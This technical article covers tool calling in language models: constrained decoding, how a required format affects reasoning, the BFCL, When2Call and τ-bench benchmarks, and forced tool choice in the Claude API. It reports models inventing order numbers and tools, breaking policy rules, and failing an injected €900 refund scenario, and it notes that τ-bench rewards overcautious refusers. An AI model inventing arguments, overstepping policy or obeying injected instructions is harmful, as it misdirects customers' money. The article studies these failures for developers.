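Methods that aim to sample from the restricted distribution are called grammar-aligned decoding. $c$ is hard to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a method that starts with an overestimate of $c$ and lowers it whenever a sample reaches an invalid prefix, which requires repeated sampling. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar. This beat ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks, without adding computation during use.

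An easier fix is for the shop to choose values that the model would write anyway and explain them in the description. The model reads the schema before it writes, so `defective` would rarely be its first choice if the definition offered a clear alternative. OpenAI similarly warns that a model using a custom grammar can drift into long or repetitive output that is valid but wrong. It suggests tightening the grammar, explaining it in the tool description, or increasing the model's reasoning.

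The distortion also hides errors, because `delayed` goes into the shop's records without an error message. Without the mask, the shop's code would receive `defective`, an invalid value, and could prompt the model to try again.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The best-known evidence that it does is *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues gave models the same tasks under increasingly strict conditions: free text, an instruction to answer in a format such as JSON, and JSON mode. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of several names. The classification tasks included DDXPlus, where the model chooses among 49 diagnoses. They averaged results over nine prompts to allow for the effect of wording.

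| Model and task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

The worst result, GPT-3.5 Turbo's on Last Letter in JSON mode, occurred because every response put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model had to answer before doing any reasoning. JSON mode helped on DDXPlus, and Tam and colleagues suggest this was because it narrowed the possible answers.

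The study also tested GPT-4o mini with a full schema enforced as it wrote, which is how strict mode works. The model scored lower on GSM8K than it did in free text (91.7% compared with 94.6%) and higher on Last Letter (86.1% compared with 83.1%). Both differences are smaller than the variation between free-text prompts, so this part of the study is weak evidence that strict mode does harm.

Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, objected that the two conditions used different prompts. It was published on 20 November 2024 by .txt, the company behind Outlines, which has a commercial interest in the answer. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or show a schema. Kurt reran three tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored one to four points higher on each. On Last Letter, with the same JSON prompt in both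 conditions, the mask raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, a difference of about six of the 150 questions. This result refutes the collapse to 7.6% but is weak evidence that the mask helps.

An independent rerun, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's result for LLaMA 3 8B. But with GPT-4o mini, free text scored clearly higher than structured output on Shuffled Objects, a task that requires tracking a series of swaps.

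To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the mask, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) held the prompt fixed and switched only the mask, testing six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. Most of the loss therefore came from the request for a format. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and calls the prompt's effect marginal, but the effect it measured, 0.2 to 5.2 points on a mathematics test, is similar in size to the one in *The Format Tax*.

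Newer commercial models seem to have little trouble with JSON. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with a JSON mask than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points under an XML grammar because it wrote placeholders instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output focused on JSON.

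Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that, under certain conditions, a mask can't hurt. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer $Y^*$ satisfies the constraint, then

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\;\ge\;P(Y^*)$$

where $P_C$ is the probability with the mask, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to $Y^*$. No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so dividing by them can't make the result smaller. In their experiments on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, masking for both format and valid answers matched or beat unmasked output from the same prompt. Rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters, helped more than rules about format, with gains of up to 17.4%.

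The theorem is compatible with the distortion in the refund example. The correct answer, `broken`, had a probability of 0.35 both before and after masking, but masking moved all the probability of the invalid answer to the valid but wrong one. Invalid and wrong answers lower an accuracy score equally, although an application can catch only the invalid ones.

For tool calls, then, the mask itself is a minor risk to reasoning. Making the model work something out while it fills in a field is a larger one. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) has the model reason freely and applies the mask only to the final answer. Reasoning models already work in this order, because they reason before the call and the schema covers only the arguments. In tests by Lee and colleagues, reasoning first significantly improved results in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in 11. They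 caution against applying these results to function calling, where a schema does more than fix the presentation. Still, if a customer returns two of three discounted items, an agent with reasoning switched off may have to calculate the refund while writing the `amount` field, so the shop should do that calculation in code.

### What a valid call can still get wrong

A schema describes the form of the arguments, so a model that has misunderstood the task can still produce arguments that fit the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores structure and meaning separately for five small models on 14 tasks. Masking removed the structural failures, but errors in meaning remained. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also checks both whether the values fit the schema and whether they are correct, while JSONSchemaBench mostly did not check correctness.

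Strict mode does not stop the model from choosing the wrong tool. If the model calls `issue_refund` when it should have looked up the order, strict mode only ensures that the refund request matches the schema.

Strict mode doesn't by itself prevent false arguments, though a developer can use the schema to rule some of them out. Once a customer has logged in, the shop could list that customer's order numbers as the only allowed values of `order_id`. The model could still pick the wrong order, but it couldn't invent a number. However, each customer would need a different schema, which would add a processing delay each time and prevent the prompt cache from reusing the tool definition. OpenAI also stores processed schemas and excludes them from its zero-data-retention option, so the order numbers would stay on its servers for a time. Checking in code that the order belongs to the customer avoids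 these problems.

Strict mode doesn't check whether a call is permitted. The €900 refund from the malicious note would arrive as `{"order_id":"4417","amount":900}`, with the string and number the schema requires, so only the limit in the shop's code would stop it.

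## What the Berkeley leaderboard and τ-bench show about free choice

Even in strict mode, the model has to choose a suitable tool at a suitable moment and give it correct arguments. Two benchmarks measure how well models do this, and the team behind each calls its own the de facto standard. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly checks individual calls. τ-bench (tau-bench) puts the model in a whole conversation with a customer and checks the database at the end.

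### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from functions and prompts that experts selected or users contributed. Each item gives the model a request and some function definitions, and a program grades the reply.

BFCL parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function's name at the top and the arguments below it, because a plain-text comparison would fail a correct call whose arguments came in a different order from the reference answer's. The checker compares this tree with the reference answer and the function's definition. According to EvalScope, a framework for running benchmarks, the comparison covers parameter names, types and structure. `get_order(order_id="4417")` would pass, but the same call with 4417 as a number would fail, because the shop's schema asks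 for a string.

This check doesn't run the functions, so it works for thousands of them. But it can reject a call that would have worked, because the reference answer doesn't include it. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports the criticism that tree matching may miss the nuances of real function calls.

For some items, BFCL runs the call instead and checks the result. A sample item in UK Government BEIS's *BFCL* has the reference call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013. The model's call must return exactly the same value.

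Conversations with several turns need another check because an early mistake can spoil the turns that follow. BFCL runs the model's calls on a simulated system and, after each turn, compares the system's state with the expected state. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, added these conversations in version 3 in September 2024. *LoopTool* (2025) reports that this version has 4,951 items, of which 1,000 have several turns.

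Some conversations leave out something the model needs, such as a function or a required argument. A guide by jonathanding explains that the model should ask the user for a missing argument, not invent a default. In the irrelevance items, none of the functions fits the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. The same situation would arise if a customer asked the shop's support agent for tomorrow's weather.

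Version 4 adds web search and memory tasks and a test of how sensitive models are to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. According to jonathanding, the search and memory tasks now make up 40% of the total score, conversations with several turns 30%, irrelevance 10%, and the single-turn calls that BFCL started with only 20%. This fits Patil and colleagues' 2025 finding that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances.

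### When the right answer is not a call

The irrelevance items record only whether the model made a call, so they can't detect when a support agent correctly calls no tool but makes up a delivery date.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, looked at what models do instead of calling. They took human-written questions from BFCL and kept those that can't be answered without a tool, for instance because the answer is in a database. They then had another model, Mixtral 8x22B, write variants of each question, so that the test contains three situations:

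- the user gives all the information a tool needs, and the model should call it;
- the user leaves out a required argument, and the model should ask for it;
- the user asks for something related that no tool can provide, and the model should admit that it can't answer.

The model can also answer directly, which is always wrong here because it would have to make the answer up. In 258 of the test's 3,652 questions, the model gets no tools, so any call it makes is to an invented tool.

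For open models, Ross and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each of four prepared answers and counted the most probable one as its choice. They couldn't do this for OpenAI's models, so they had GPT-4 Turbo classify those models' free-form replies to 300 of the questions. The table shows the results alongside the same models' scores on BFCL version 2.

| Model | When2Call: right behaviour | When2Call: calls an invented tool when it has none | BFCL: correct calls | BFCL: no call on irrelevance items |
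|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 22% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 26% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.2% | 41% | 76.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% | 69.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% | 68.3% | 36.5% |
| xLAM 7B | 42.7% | 24% | 58.3% | 79.8% |

A high irrelevance score on BFCL did not reliably mean a high score on When2Call. xLAM 7B made no call on almost 80% of BFCL's irrelevance items, but chose the right behaviour on fewer than half of the When2Call questions. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest irrelevance score in the table and the highest When2Call score. One reason is that the tools in BFCL's irrelevance items often have little to do with the question, so the mismatch is easy to spot. When2Call includes subtler cases, such as a student who asks for grades when the only tool reads student records.

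The models also made different kinds of errors. The Llama models called tools nearly all the time. Qwen and xLAM often correctly avoided calling a tool, but rarely responded that they couldn't answer. Instead, they made up an answer or responded with requests for more information. When an argument was missing, they requested it more than half the time, but often invented it. For OpenAI's models, the rates of invented tools are rough because only 18 of the 300 questions came without tools.

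Ross and colleagues suspect the training data, which contains many examples of calls and few of models declining to call. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary tool-calling data and then tried two ways of adding their own examples of declining. When they mixed these into the supervised training, correct calls on BFCL fell from 62.2% to 57.5% because the model declined too often. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers kept correct calls at 62.5%, raised the When2Call score from 49.1% to 70%, and cut the rate of invented tools from 19% to 1.2%.

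These results describe models from 2024, and Ross and colleagues estimate that about 8% of their questions have quality problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, which suggests that the balance has since shifted.

When2Call barely tests for needless calls in the everyday sense, where a model looks up something it could have answered by itself. Ross and colleagues removed such questions, including most arithmetic, because the right choice depends on how the developer weighs accuracy against cost and waiting time. For the support agent, a second lookup of order 4417 costs a fraction of a cent, while a needless refund costs €39.

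### A simulated customer with a policy to follow

BFCL and When2Call score one decision or a short series of them. A support agent has to get a whole conversation right, with a customer who supplies information bit by bit. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, built *τ-bench* to test this.

The original test has two settings. The retail setting has 115 tasks, 15 tools and a database of 1,000 orders. The airline setting has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 2,000 reservations. Each has a policy document with rules for what the agent may do. The tools' code enforces some of these rules. For example, it returns an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. The policy sets the number of free bags for each type of passenger, but the agent enters the number of bags to be paid for, and the tool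 accepts that number without checking it against the policy.

A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

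When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0,1\}$$

$r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle to her credit card, and the messages must contain 54.04 and 41.64. τ-bench therefore doesn't penalise needless lookups either.

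This check is quick and needs no human judgement, but it can pass an agent that broke the rules. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires, and still leave the database in the correct state.

In the main τ-bench experiments, each model received the policy as its system prompt and chose at every step whether to write to the customer or call a tool. This is function calling in the narrow sense, and it worked better than having the models write their actions as text, as in ReAct. In 2024, GPT-4o scored highest, completing 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus completed 44.2% and 34.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0% and 10.8%.

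### pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't measure how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

Suppose the agent handles the broken kettle correctly in 90% of runs. The chance that it does so eight times in a row is

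$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

If eight customers write in with this problem, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them gets the wrong outcome.

In practice nobody knows the true 90%, so testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If they run a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

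The lower term counts the ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$, and the upper term counts those that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and $k=8$, 9 of the 45 possible picks avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 20%.

That is far from 43%, even though 90% of the runs succeeded. Had the tenth run also succeeded, the estimate would have been 100%. The formula is unbiased, so the estimates average 43% over many sets of ten runs, but the estimate for a single task varies a lot. Averaging over a hundred tasks removes much of this variation.

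Programmers already used a similar-looking measure, pass@k, for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With eight attempts that each have a 90% chance of success, pass@k is practically 100%. This measure makes sense for code, where a developer can run tests and keep the version that works, but not for refunds, because a later success doesn't recover the money that an earlier run sent to the wrong person.

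GPT-4o's pass^8 in the retail setting was below 25%, compared with an average success rate of about 61%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only 2%. The real figure is higher because GPT-4o completes some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A shop can therefore run its common cases many times and hand the unreliable ones to employees.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from skill. In the kettle example, this ratio is 0.43/0.9, or about 0.48. GPT-4o's ratio in 2024 was about 0.4.

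An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of a project that runs agents on public benchmarks, rates how reproducible an agent's outcomes are when it repeats a task. An agent with 80.8% accuracy scored 0.65, while one with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69 because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. The best agent on the list had 83.1% accuracy and scored 0.77.

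### Which decisions go wrong

Yao and colleagues read 115 GPT-4o conversations from the retail setting, one for each task. Forty had failed. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed, and the other 36 failed because of the agent's mistakes.

Of the 36 failures, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information for the customer. The agent usually picked the right tool but filled in its arguments incorrectly. In one case, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that matched. Another 25% were wrong decisions. Under the policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent should collect all the items first. In one conversation, it exchanged a single item straight away and could no longer exchange the other. In the remaining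 19%, the agent did only part of what the customer had asked, for example by correcting the address on one order when several had the wrong one.

The models invented some arguments. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 calls per retail task with the identifier of a nonexistent customer, product, order or item. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.08, and 6.34 when it wrote its actions as text. An invented identifier usually produces an error, and the agent can try again.

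OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models, publishes its own test results on a page titled *τ²-Bench*. The page describes a newer run in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, handled an airline conversation. The model first tried to change a booking, using a reservation number that the customer had never given and a passenger named John Doe who wasn't in the database. After it found the real booking, it sent a change that listed one passenger instead of two. The tool returned an error, and the model repeated the identical call four more times. The arguments in all these calls fitted the tool's schema.

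The 2024 study also removed the policy from the prompt to test whether the agents were using it. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points in the retail setting, so most of its successes there came from common sense. Its score fell by 22.4 points in the airline setting, where the rules are more arbitrary.

GPT-4o mini applied a rule inconsistently in a task that OpenRouter describes. A customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance, which the policy forbids. In one run the model looked up the booking, cancelled it and promised a refund of $208. In another run it cited the 24-hour rule and refused. The rule depends only on facts in the booking, so an airline could have the cancellation tool check it, and the customer would then get the same answer every time.

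### Successors and current scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools. To repair a phone connection, the agent has to talk the customer through steps that only the customer can carry out. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves. That gap has since closed for the strongest models, at least in the scores on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, where Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 99.3% and GPT-5.4 has 98.9%.

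Sierra's *τ³-Bench* followed on 18 March 2026, according to Barres. It includes a banking setting, which *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The policy is now spread over about 700 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant ones before it can act. Some tools appear only in these documents, so the agent is not limited to the list of tools it starts with.

| Setting | Year of result | Highest-scoring model | Success rate |
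|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, original tasks | 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% |
| Airline, original tasks | 2024 | GPT-4o | 35.2% |
| Telecom | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% |
| Banking | 2026 | GPT-5.2 | about 25.5% |
| Airline, as run by OpenRouter | 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% |

Difficulty finding the right documents explains only part of the low banking score. When Sierra gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the success rate rose to just 40%. The agents still had to work out how the rules applied to the customer and make several calls in the right order, such as freezing a card, opening a dispute and issuing a temporary credit. Shi and colleagues also report that reliability fell sharply over repeated trials. These results are from March 2026 and predate the GPT-6 models.

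Sierra also tested agents that speak with the customer. Text models completed about 85% of the tasks with reasoning and about 54% without it. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor line. Many failed at the first step, when the customer had to identify themselves. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it passes a wrong argument to the lookup that every later step depends on.

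On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's airline ranking with 80.0%, and the next 27 entries were within four points of it. Repeated runs of a single model often vary by two points or more, so the order of these entries means little. Costs vary much more than scores. GPT-5.1 cost $0.39 per task, while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 75.8% for less than a cent.

### Faulty tasks and what the checker misses

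Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the remaining failures. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the policy. An agent that follows the policy can fail such a task. HAL now also offers a cleaned version with the other 26 tasks, and the consistency figures above come from that version.

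For τ³-Bench, Sierra also corrected expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the marking, drawing on an audit by Amazon and proposals from Anthropic, among others. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. But according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test from October, the benchmark still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer, and its way of combining scores overestimates some models.

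Because of the repairs, the airline scores of 35.2% and 80.0% come from different versions of the tasks, so the rise between them overstates or understates the models' progress by an unknown amount.

The scoring has other weaknesses. When the policy calls for a refusal, the expected result is an unchanged database, so an agent that refused every request would pass those tasks. OpenRouter notes that this inflates the scores of overly cautious models and gives even weak models a fairly high minimum score. The check on messages looks for an exact string, so it can reject reasonable answers. In a task where the customer's savings come to $23,553, an agent that writes "$23,552.50" fails. GPT-4o mini deserved to fail the same task because, after downgrading all five bookings correctly, it told the customer that the savings were $14,965.

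Ross and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scores on BFCL's irrelevance items were already nearing the maximum. BFCL's maintainers have kept adding harder categories, which keeps the total score informative but makes totals from different versions hard to compare.

### Simulated customers and tidy tools

The language model that plays the customer makes mistakes of its own. According to OpenRouter, it can end the conversation before the agent has finished, give away its hidden instructions, or keep a stuck agent going until the run reaches the 200-step limit and scores zero. The scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, *SEATauBench* uses a Qwen model and *MAD-OPD* uses Claude Opus 4.6, so their results aren't directly comparable.

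Real customers may also behave differently from any of these models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in τ-bench tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and compared their behaviour with that of simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Yao and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They conceded that a simulated customer who approves the wrong lamp without checking it is a flaw in the test, but added that real customers do such things too and that the agent has to cope with them.

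The simulated customers also don't hide instructions to the agent in order notes. A different benchmark, AgentDojo, tests how agents handle such instructions. The lists of tools are short, and an agent with hundreds of tools faces a harder choice.

The benchmark tools are tidier than many companies' tools. Yao and colleagues designed the simplest databases and tools they could, so that each task would have one right outcome. BFCL's user-contributed functions are somewhat untidy, like real software, but a published score is still weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its `get_order` description reads only "Gets an order." To find out, the shop would have to write test conversations for its own tools and run each one many times.

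## Forced tool choice in the Claude API and its removal from newer models

The agents in τ-bench could decide at every step whether to write to the customer or call a tool. A developer who doesn't want to leave that decision to the model can set `tool_choice`. In the Claude API, the values `any` and `tool` force a call, but most models Anthropic has released since September 2026 reject them.

### The four settings

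In the Claude API, `auto` lets the model decide whether to call a tool and is the default when a request contains tools. `any` requires the model to call at least one tool, and `tool` requires it to call a tool that the developer names. `none` prevents tool calls and is the default when a request contains no tools. Each setting applies to one request, so an application can change it during a conversation.

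OpenAI and Google offer the same four options, though OpenAI's name for `any` is `required`. Kimi, a Chinese family of models, uses OpenAI's values.

When a developer names a function, OpenAI promises exactly one call to it, whereas Claude may also call other tools. Changing `tool_choice` during a conversation with Claude can also cost money. Anthropic warned in July 2026 that the change invalidates the cached messages, though the tool definitions and system prompt stay cached. At Claude Opus 5's prices, 20,000 tokens of conversation cost $0.10 without the cache and $0.01 with it. The shop would lose little by forcing `get_order` on the first message and then switching to `auto`, because the conversation is still short. Developers using Kimi can change the setting on every request without losing the cache.

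### Two tweets, with and without a forced call

*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024) is a notebook, a document that combines code with its printed results, that demonstrates the settings. It dates from May 2024, but its current results come from Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for fast, high-volume work that Anthropic released in October 2026.

Albert begins with `auto` and a mock web search tool. The system prompt tells the model to search only when it can't answer confidently. The model answers directly when asked who won the Super Bowl in 2022, but calls the search tool when asked who won the most recent one. Albert warns that Claude often calls tools too readily and recommends a detailed prompt to prevent this.

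The next example deliberately leaves out such a prompt. The application is meant to rate the sentiment of tweets, and the model has two tools. `print_sentiment_scores` takes a positive, a negative and a neutral score, each between 0 and 1, and `calculator` adds two numbers. Albert sends the model two tweets with no instructions. In one, the writer has just made an incredible meal. In the other, the writer had four cats, has adopted two more and asks readers to guess the total.

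| Tweet | Setting | Model's response | Thinking tokens | Total output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | `auto` | Asks what the person made | 159 | 204 |
| Cats | `auto` | Calls `calculator` with 4 and 2 | 73 | 144 |
| Meal | `tool`, naming `print_sentiment_scores` | Scores of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 | 0 | 90 |
| Cats | `tool`, naming `print_sentiment_scores` | Scores of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, and a call to `calculator` | 0 | 157 |

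With `auto`, the model never called the sentiment tool. It noted in its thinking (Anthropic's term for reasoning) that the user hadn't asked for sentiment analysis, which was a sensible reading of a message that contained only a tweet. Albert later adds an instruction to analyse the tweet's sentiment and returns to `auto`, but prints no result for that version, so the notebook doesn't show whether a clear instruction would have worked as well as forcing the tool call. With one run per tweet and setting, it also can't show how often the model goes wrong.

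The model chooses the sentiment scores as it writes the arguments for `print_sentiment_scores`, which does no analysis itself. Forcing the call is a way to get the scores in a fixed format. OpenAI suggested the same technique in 2023 with a made-up `extract_people_data` function.

In the last row, the model called the required tool but also made a harmless call to the calculator. An extra `issue_refund` call alongside a forced `get_order` would be harmful. Albert's remedy is to set `disable_parallel_tool_use` to true inside `tool_choice`, which limits the response to one call.

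### A text-message assistant that always calls a tool

Albert uses `any` for an assistant that can reach its users only by text message, so an ordinary written answer would never arrive. The assistant has two tools, `send_text_to_user` and `get_customer_info`. The system prompt forbids looking up a customer who hasn't given a username.

When a user asks for help looking up an order, the model sends a text requesting their username. When the user includes the username jenny76, the model calls `get_customer_info`. When the user writes gibberish, the model sends a text saying it isn't sure it understood.

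This works because the model has to call a tool, but it can still ask the user a question or say no through `send_text_to_user`. If `get_customer_info` were the only tool, the model would have to supply a username even for the gibberish.

The sample code has two limitations that a real application would need to fix. It reads only the last item in the response, so if the model requested two calls, as it did with the cats, the code would ignore the first one. It also handles only one response per message. The usual loop runs until the model returns a response without tool calls, which never happens if every request uses the setting `any`. An application could end its turn when the model sends a text message, or go back to `auto` after the first call. Kimi recommends going back to `auto` when the model has to search for tools first.

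### How the API forces a call

With `any` or `tool`, the API prefills the assistant's message, according to Anthropic, meaning that it writes the beginning of the model's answer. This beginning contains the tokens that open a tool call, so the model can only continue the call. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact text of the prefill. Presumably it includes the tool's name for `tool` and stops before the name for `any`.

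Prefilling doesn't enforce the schema for the arguments, so developers still need strict mode for that.

Because the response starts inside a call, the model can't write an explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. It also can't think first, so the forced runs in Albert's notebook used no thinking tokens. Anthropic's documentation states that testing has shown forcing "should not reduce performance", but gives no figures. The documentation already included that sentence in July 2026, before most of the models that reject forcing came out.

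There is some reason to doubt forced tool choice for tasks that require reasoning. Anthropic's older page *Choosing a model* describes Claude Opus 3 writing out its step-by-step reasoning before a call when the setting was `auto`. Forcing a call also removed that text. Scoring the sentiment of an enthusiastic tweet hardly requires such reasoning, but calculating a refund for two of three discounted items does.

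For current models, Anthropic advises developers against trying to restore the reasoning by adding a field for it to the tool's schema, before the answer field. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, because Anthropic restricts requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning. A field for a short explanation or the supporting evidence is acceptable.

### A forced refund without an order number

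Suppose a customer writes only that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop has set `tool_choice` to `{"type": "tool", "name": "issue_refund"}`, and the function requires an order number and an amount. The customer has given neither, so the model might return these arguments:

```json
{"order_id": "1234", "amount": 40}
```

It made up both values, and strict mode would accept them. If order 1234 exists and the shop's code doesn't check who placed it, €40 goes to a stranger.

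Forcing the call makes an occasional mistake certain. Suppose that with `auto` the model asks for the order number in 95 of 100 such conversations and invents one in the other five. With a forced call, it invents one in all 100. If a tenth of the invented numbers belong to real orders, the share of conversations that involve somebody else's order rises from one in 200 to one in ten.

In July 2026 Anthropic advised developers to use its Opus model for ambiguous requests because it asks for clarification when needed, and warned that Haiku models may infer missing arguments. Forcing a call removes this advantage of Opus because the model can no longer ask. Haiku 5.5, released after that advice, did ask for a username in Albert's example, where it had a tool for asking.

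The shop should therefore force a call only when the model has the information it needs. For `get_order`, ordinary code could check that the customer's message contains a four-digit number before setting `tool_choice`, or the schema could allow `null`. The shop has no good reason to force `issue_refund`, since the right answer to a refund request may be a question or a refusal.

### The models that reject forced calls

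Anthropic's documentation from July 2026 listed one model that didn't accept `any` or `tool`, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that most of the new models since then don't accept them either.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Forced calls | Thinking before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Accepted | On by default, optional |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Rejected | Always on |
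| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Rejected | Always on |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Rejected | On by default, optional |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Accepted | On by default |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Rejected | Always on |

Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, follow the same rules as Fable 5.1 and 5.2. "Always on" means the developer can't switch thinking off, though the model determines how much to think about each request.

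The API rejects a request with the unsupported setting and returns an error, so an application that forces calls stops working when its developer changes the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The error also affects developers who have never used Anthropic's settings directly. LiteLLM, which provides one interface to many vendors' models, translates OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`, so a request with `required` sent through LiteLLM works on Fable 5 but fails on Fable 5.1.

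Sonnet 5.5 rejects both forced tool calls and prefilled messages, so developers can't rebuild the feature by prefilling the message themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* says that Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 already rejected prefilled messages but still accepted forced calls.

### Anthropic's reason for the change

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* gives this reason for removing forced tool choice. Thinking is always on for this model, and a forced call would skip it. The model would then write its reasoning into the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse.

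In a forced refund call, for example, the model might put half of its calculation into a text field such as `reason`.

Anthropic published no measurements with this explanation, which doesn't cover every case. Fable 5 also has thinking always on but accepts forced calls, so always-on thinking is not a technical obstacle. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced calls even when developers turn off thinking before the answer and there is no such thinking to skip.

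Anthropic may have removed forced tool choice because the newer models depend more on thinking, so forced calls hurt their performance more. It may also have wanted most of its new models to follow the same rule. Anthropic hasn't confirmed either inference, and neither explains by itself why Haiku 5.5 is an exception. That may be because developers of high-volume applications have more use for short, forced responses.

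### What Anthropic recommends instead

The right substitute depends on why the developer was forcing a call.

| Purpose | Substitute | Guarantee compared with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Get data in a fixed format | Structured outputs, which apply a schema to the model's answer | The format is still guaranteed |
| Have the model use a tool for a request | `auto`, strict mode, and an instruction that names the tool | The arguments match the schema, but the model may not call the tool |
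| Require a tool at one point in a conversation | A system message after the customer's latest message | The model may not call the tool |

Structured outputs suit the tweet example well because the application used the forced call only to get three scores in a set format. The model can now think before it fills in the scores.
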